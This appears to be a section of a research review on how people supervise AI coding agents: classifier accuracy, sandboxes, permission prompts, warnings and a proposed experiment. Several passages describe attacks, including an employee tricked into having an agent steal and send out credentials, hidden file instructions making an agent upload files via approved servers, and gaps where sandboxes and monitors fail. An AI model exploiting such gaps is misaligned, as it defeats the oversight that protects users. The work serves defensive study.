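| Kind of action | Known dangerous actions blocked | Sampled blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting data | 72 of 80 (90%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Sending data outside the company | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Changing other people's jobs or systems | 22 of 40 (55%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

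The classifier's developers need all of these figures to see where it fails. It catches nearly every dangerous upload but blocks far too many harmless ones, perhaps because it doesn't recognize the company's own storage. It also misses nearly half of the dangerous changes to other people's systems, which the overall recall of 85% doesn't show. The interval for recall in that category runs from 40% to 69%, so the developers should collect more cases before deciding whether a new version has improved it.

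For a user deciding what to do about a blocked upload, the most useful figure is the precision for that kind of block, stated as a count, such as "four of the 100 blocked uploads that the maker examined were dangerous." Recall doesn't help at this point, because the classifier has already flagged the upload. The user also needs to know which file the agent is trying to send and where. If checking takes one minute and a leak would cause ten hours of work, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a leak exceeds 1 in 600, and in this example it is 1 in 25.

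Recall and coverage matter earlier, when the user is deciding whether to let the agent work unattended. Someone about to give the agent access to a shared computing cluster should know that the classifier stops only about half of the dangerous actions against other people's jobs. After the agent has finished, the user needs to know what the classifier left unexamined, such as 31 file edits that nobody has read.

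## Which changes to checkers and prompts improve human oversight?

Facebook's developers fixed far more warnings once the warnings appeared during code review, although the analysis hadn't changed. Changing how and when a coding agent prompts people for attention might likewise help them catch more faults. Researchers have proposed many such changes but have tested few of them on people supervising coding agents.

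### Removing prompts with a sandbox

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent has to ask only before going beyond fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code's shell commands. By default, a command and any program it starts can change files only in the current folder and connect only to approved servers.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure comes from a real coding agent, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the reduction or say whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. If one prompt in 1,000 were for a dangerous command and the sandbox removed only harmless prompts, about one in 160 of the remaining prompts would be for a dangerous command. That is still rare enough for users to expect the next prompt to be harmless.

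The stronger argument for a sandbox is that it works even when nobody reads the permission prompts. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included stealing login credentials. Claude Code sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether the user asked for an action would not have flagged the theft, because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox that limits access to files and network connections would still have stopped it.

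A sandbox still leaves gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the shell sandbox, and an agent that can edit a project can also damage it, even in a sandbox. An agent can also leak data through approved servers. The sandbox in Cowork, another Anthropic product, had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers, and hidden instructions in a file made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account there.

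### Letting users set rules in advance

Users can also reduce prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with a third group of 35 people in the experiment on email, travel and shopping. Before the simulated day began, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Set rules first |
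|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 67% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced prompts but made protection worse, and the time saved could be due to chance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for those actions. But the group with rules also blocked less overreach in total, even counting automatic blocks. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. Participants had no software background, so developers might use such rules better.

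Narrower permissions are another option. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that lets a user approve a type of action within a boundary and asks again if the agent tries to cross it. The 16 participants granted limited permissions 46% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the comparison system. Limited permissions reduce the damage from a careless approval, but the result doesn't show that people judged the requests any better. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

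### Interrupting for risky or irreversible actions

A prompt is worth showing if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the interruption. Suppose answering a prompt takes one minute. If a bad edit takes two minutes to undo, the prompt is worth showing only when the edit is more likely than not to be bad. If a bad deletion would destroy 50 hours of work, a 1 in 3,000 chance that the deletion is bad is enough to justify the prompt.

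Those thresholds hold only if the user always spots the problem. If users refuse only 14% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold for the deletion rises to about 1 in 420, and the prompt about the edit is never worth showing. Agents should therefore save prompts for actions that are hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that each prompt show whether the user can reverse the action.

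In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe an experimental coding agent that learns when to interrupt. They first surveyed 21 people who used coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Respondents' most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12).

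Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as never changing the settings of a live system. It then scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the published demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig lists them for later inspection. If an action scores below 0.20, Hedwig stops and prompts the developer for a decision. Each decision adjusts the scoring.

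Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig without human participants. They trained it on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, then gave it two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. An AI model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to approve. For comparison, they gave Claude Code each developer's preferences as written instructions.

| Simulated developer | Changes that needed approval | Hedwig | Claude Code |
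|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked twice, both times correctly |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Hedwig missed nothing the cautious developer cared about, but it interrupted the permissive developer unnecessarily four times. The counts exclude Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and each system ran only once per condition, so the test shows little more than that the design can work.

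Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone, which matters greatly in deciding whether to interrupt the developer. It also learns from approvals, including any that a developer gives by reflex. Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes, but nobody has tested whether that solves the problem.

### Making requests easier to check

People may approve a bad request because checking it takes too much work. In the office-assistant experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a prompt with more context made people less likely to approve unsafe requests, but they took more than twice as long to decide.

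Li, Dai and colleagues examined how warnings interact with the difficulty of checking in *Are You Sure?* (2026). They gave 303 people realistic tasks with AI agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. The nine tasks included work on a code repository, but most did not involve programming.

| Warning | People | Noticed a risk | Correctly identified the problem |
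|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed notice | 183 | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 60 | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, the share of people who noticed a risk rose from 10% to 50%. In an email task that required more detailed checking, it rose only from 9% to 15%. These figures are rough because the 60 people who saw alerts were spread across nine tasks.

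People who saw the alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was safe. A developer could make the same mistake about a coding agent that displays many security warnings.

Coding agents could make checking easier by showing what a command would do. Before asking the user about `python3 setup.py`, for example, the agent could run it in an isolated copy of the project and list the files it deleted. The user could then judge the list instead of the script. Automated checkers already use this method, but its benefit to human reviewers is untested. It takes computing time and can miss effects on systems outside the copy.

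Tests can also make code easier to check, unless the developer has to verify the tests too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests save effort when they record a requirement once. In the earlier billing task, for example, before the agent started work, a developer could have written a test that included a refund. The developer would have had to think of the refund in advance, and Wang and colleagues did not test this approach in an experiment.

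### Highlighting code that probably needs editing

Highlighting directs a reviewer to the code most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers, who each corrected three short pieces of AI-written Python. One kind marked words or symbols that the AI model had given a low probability. The other marked those that other programmers had usually changed when correcting the same code.

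| | No highlights | Low-probability code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Low probability was a poor guide to mistakes because a model can split probability among several good names for a variable and assign high probability to wrong code. Highlights based on likely edits looked more useful. Work took less time and test scores were higher than with no highlights, but neither difference was statistically significant.

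These highlights also had an advantage in the experiment, because they marked what at least four of six programmers had already changed when correcting the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet.

Highlights could also make people neglect the rest of the code. In one task, deleting a highlighted zero made the code pass every test but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers with that highlight missed the remaining fault, compared with two of the 11 without highlights. The groups are too small to show that the highlight caused this, but the three who missed the fault with the highlight finished faster on average than the two who missed it without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested code completions. An agent's change can span many files, so directing attention might help more there, but neglecting the rest of the code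 might also do more harm.

### Making people judge before they see the verdict

A reviewer who sees "no issues found" first may look only for reasons to agree. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by making people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with participants who saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

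The results below cover 199 people and concern the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Based on the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

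That loss matters more when an AI is nearly always right. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time and these effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce overall accuracy by almost five percentage points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a faulty change did far more harm than questioning a sound one, as with code that handles payments.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its review tools by user ratings might therefore reject the designs that prevent the most mistakes. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing than those who don't. Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 permission prompts would add 50 minutes to a session.

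Human effort may be better directed at reviewing a plan than at approving each command. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a study in which 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. A design that made them examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most without increasing mental effort, although participants considered a different design more helpful. Claude Code users already reject many of its plans, so a question about assumptions would come at a point when they are willing to object.

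In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) proposes asking code reviewers which failure they expect before they see the test results, but warns that they may learn to type meaningless text to get past the question. These experiments didn't involve coding agents, and people who face the same question hundreds of times may answer it as automatically as they approve prompts.

### Planted dangers and changing warnings

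Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and then tell screeners whether they noticed them. Screeners then see threats more often, which should reduce misses. The practice also reveals mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

A coding agent could do the same by occasionally displaying a dangerous command that has no effect if the user approves it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, planting about 19 more per 1,000 would raise the share to one in 50. A team could also use the planted commands to estimate the share of dangerous commands its developers catch, which approval rates don't measure. If a developer refused 14 of 20 planted commands, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%.

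Anthropic's tester experiment used planted commands only to measure attention, not to improve it. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that simulated attacks can teach caution. Among people who noticed an attack in the groups with the stronger warnings, more than 90% said they would be more careful in future. But this figure excludes people who missed the attack, and the researchers didn't test whether those who noticed it caught the next one. Planted commands also take time, and a user who knows about them might dismiss a real danger as another test.

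Varying a warning's color, layout or wording is meant to reduce habituation. The warning should look less familiar, so people may keep noticing it for longer. Chrome's redesigned identity warning led more users to turn back, but a single redesign can't show whether continual changes would keep working.

Changing prompt colors also can't make up for a checker whose alarms are mostly false, because users would spend most of the extra attention on false alarms. Moving buttons around could slow users down or make them click the wrong one. It might be better to keep routine prompts the same and use a distinct design only for irreversible actions, so that users can recognize those actions by the prompt's appearance. Both approaches still need testing with coding agents.

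Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend changes to the work itself, including training people to recognize fatigue and rotating reviewers. They base this on research into other kinds of automation. In software, a fresh reviewer may be more alert but know less about the project.

### An experiment with coding agents

One experiment could test whether precise alarms, fewer prompts and disclosed accuracy help developers catch more dangers. Each developer would supervise a coding agent for one session in an isolated project. Every permission prompt would show a command and whether a checker had flagged it. Researchers would randomly assign developers to one of the eight combinations of these conditions:

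| What varies | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the checker's alarms | 1 of 2 correct | 1 of 10 correct |
| Prompts per session | 20 | 125 |
| Checker's accuracy | Told to developers as counts | Not disclosed |

Each session would contain two dangerous commands at random points, one that the checker flagged and one that it passed. As in Anthropic's experiment, only the displayed text would be dangerous. Reducing the prompts from 125 to 20 matches the 84% cut that Anthropic reported for its sandbox, but it also makes dangerous commands a larger share of the prompts. The experiment would therefore measure the combined effect of both changes.

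The main measure would be the share of developers who refuse each dangerous command. Researchers should also count refusals of harmless commands, to distinguish developers who recognize danger from those who refuse more of everything. At the end, each developer would review the agent's finished code, which would contain one bug that the tests miss, to show whether answering more prompts leaves people less attentive to the code.

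With about 500 developers, a comparison of the two versions of any one condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 25% in the share who refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic recruited twice that number. Testing whether the conditions change each other's effects, such as whether disclosure helps only when alarms are imprecise, would take more people.

If imprecise alarms make developers dismiss warnings, fewer developers will refuse the flagged command when only one alarm in ten is correct. Their responses to the command that the checker passed would help show whether developers who distrust a checker read what it passes more carefully or stop reading altogether. The laboratory experiments did not settle this.
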